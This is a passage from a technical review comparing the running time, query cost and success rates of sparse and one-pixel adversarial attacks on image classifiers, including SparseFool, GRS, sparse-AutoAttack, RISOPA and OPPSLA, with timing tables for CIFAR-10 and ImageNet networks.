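The one-pixel attack was slowest on MNIST, which has the smallest images. It needed a median of 74 pixels there, and every pixel budget that fails requires a full search. If the budget rose one pixel at a time and each search used 40,000 queries, reaching 74 pixels would take almost three million queries. A binary search over budgets would avoid most of them.

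JSMA considers colour values in pairs, which makes it much slower on larger images. A CIFAR-10 image has about 15 times as many pairs as an MNIST image, and JSMA took 10 to 13 times as long to attack it. A 224×224 image has about 2,400 times as many pairs as a CIFAR-10 image. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, JSMA would take more than four hours per image at that size.

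SparseFool scales much better because each gradient covers all the colour values. It took 15 times as long on the ImageNet VGG-16 as on the CIFAR-10 VGG-19, although each run of the ImageNet network takes roughly 39 times as much arithmetic. One likely reason for the difference is that a single small image leaves part of a graphics processor idle. The number of rounds may also have differed.

Depth had a smaller effect. On 224×224 images, SparseFool took 1.6 times as long on ResNet-101 as on VGG-16, although ResNet-101 has six times as many layers. It took twice as long on DenseNet-161, which has ten times as many layers as VGG-16.

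An attack can need more pixels and still run faster. On a ResNet-18 trained against small changes to every pixel, SparseFool changed about twice as many pixels as on the ordinary ResNet-18, but its average time fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a more recent comparison, in which all the attacks ran on one Nvidia L40 graphics processor in batches of 500 images. The table shows the time in seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 10,000 steps per image. The last column is the total for the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack.

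| Network and pixel budget | GRS | One version of sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 5 pixels | 138 | 117 | 292 | 527 |
| ResNet-18 trained against a small $\ell_2$ distance, 20 pixels | 139 | 138 | 423 | 699 |
| ResNet-18 trained against a small change to every value, 20 pixels | 166 | 172 | 277 | 622 |

GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the three attacks combined. The totals assume that both versions of sparse PGD take the same time and that every attack runs on every image. In normal use, sparse-AutoAttack skips images that an earlier attack has already fooled, so the time it saves relative to the listed totals depends on how many images remain.

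The gap in running time is larger than the gap in the number of network runs. GRS uses the equivalent of up to 30,000 runs per image, and sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 70,000, or 2.3 times as many. Sparse-RS accounts for only 10,000 of sparse-AutoAttack's runs, yet its official code took about two to three times as long as GRS on two of the networks and 1.7 times as long on the third. The number of runs therefore predicts running time poorly when the attacks use different software.

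These attacks stop searching for changes to an image once they fool the network, so a resistant network takes longer to test. GRS failed on only about 5% to 6% of the images in these timing tests. On sTRADES, the network trained against few-pixel changes, GRS left 58% of images correctly labelled, and each of those would use all 10,000 steps.

More computation makes the attack slightly stronger. On the ResNet-18 trained against small changes to every value, one 10,000-step run of the earlier version of GRS left a robust accuracy of 4.3% at 20 pixels. Extending the run to 23,000 steps lowered this to 3.6%, while two separate runs of 10,000 steps lowered it to 3.3%. Two runs beat the longer run on 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, despite using only 20,000 steps in total. A search can get stuck, and restarting it seems to help more than adding steps.

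### Faster searches for a single pixel

Researchers have also tried to make black-box one-pixel attacks cheaper. Zhou (2022), in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested different optimisers and starting positions.

*RISOPA* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates the choice of pixel from the choice of colour. The attack first tests every pixel once, moving each colour channel to whichever end of its range is farther away. It keeps the 30 pixels whose changes give the target class the highest probability, then adjusts the colour of each in small steps that raise that probability.

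This works because choosing the colour, the second part of the problem, is fairly simple. When the researchers varied the colour of a promising pixel, the target class's probability usually had only a few shallow local peaks, so following the slope uphill is more efficient than recombining random candidates.

The attack was run on six CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 correctly labelled images for each, and compared with differential evolution on the same computer. The table gives the average time in seconds for untargeted attacks that look for the most confident wrong answer, counting only images on which every method compared succeeded.

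| Network | Layers | Differential evolution | RISOPA | Success rate, differential evolution / RISOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 8 | 37.1 | 6.1 | 64% / 65% |
| PureCNN | 16 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 20% / 19% |
| NiN | 33 | 53.4 | 9.3 | 30% / 29% |
| WideResNet | 54 | 63.9 | 17.1 | 25% / 26% |
| ResNet | 113 | 62.4 | 10.2 | 32% / 32% |
| DenseNet | 354 | 112.8 | 27.9 | 25% / 25% |

RISOPA was 4.8 times as fast on average. A second version, which looks for the smallest colour change, was 2.6 times as fast as an earlier attack with the same goal. A third, which stops at the first success, took 0.5 to 2.3 seconds per image.

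The two methods search in very different ways but had almost identical success rates. This suggests that differential evolution finds most of the one-pixel attacks that exist on CIFAR-10, and that for many of the images where it fails, no such attack exists. Both methods could still miss attacks that use the same unusual colours.

Deeper networks generally took longer to attack, even though the images were the same size. Differential evolution took three times as long on DenseNet as on LeNet. DenseNet has 44 times as many layers by the researchers' count, which seems to include layers without learned weights. Success rates did not consistently rise or fall with depth, and the 113-layer ResNet was easier to fool than the 16-layer PureCNN.

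RISOPA's first stage tests every pixel once, which takes 1,024 queries on a CIFAR-10 image but would take 50,176 on a 224×224 ImageNet image. That is more than the one-pixel attack's limit of 40,000. Nam and colleagues leave high-resolution images for future work. An attacker could test a coarse grid of pixels first, since neighbours of an effective pixel often work too, but the grid might miss small vulnerable areas.

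Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, generate a search program for the attacker. Their tool, OPPSLA, starts with a sketch, which is a program with some of its conditions left blank, and fills in the blanks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the resulting programs often needed about a tenth as many queries as existing attacks, with a success rate at least as high.

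Differential evolution starts a new search for every image, whereas an attacker can reuse one of these programs. According to the journal version of *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, the programs also work on classifiers other than the ones they were made for. Creating a program presumably takes many queries too, but the attacker only has to make them once and can then use the program on many images.
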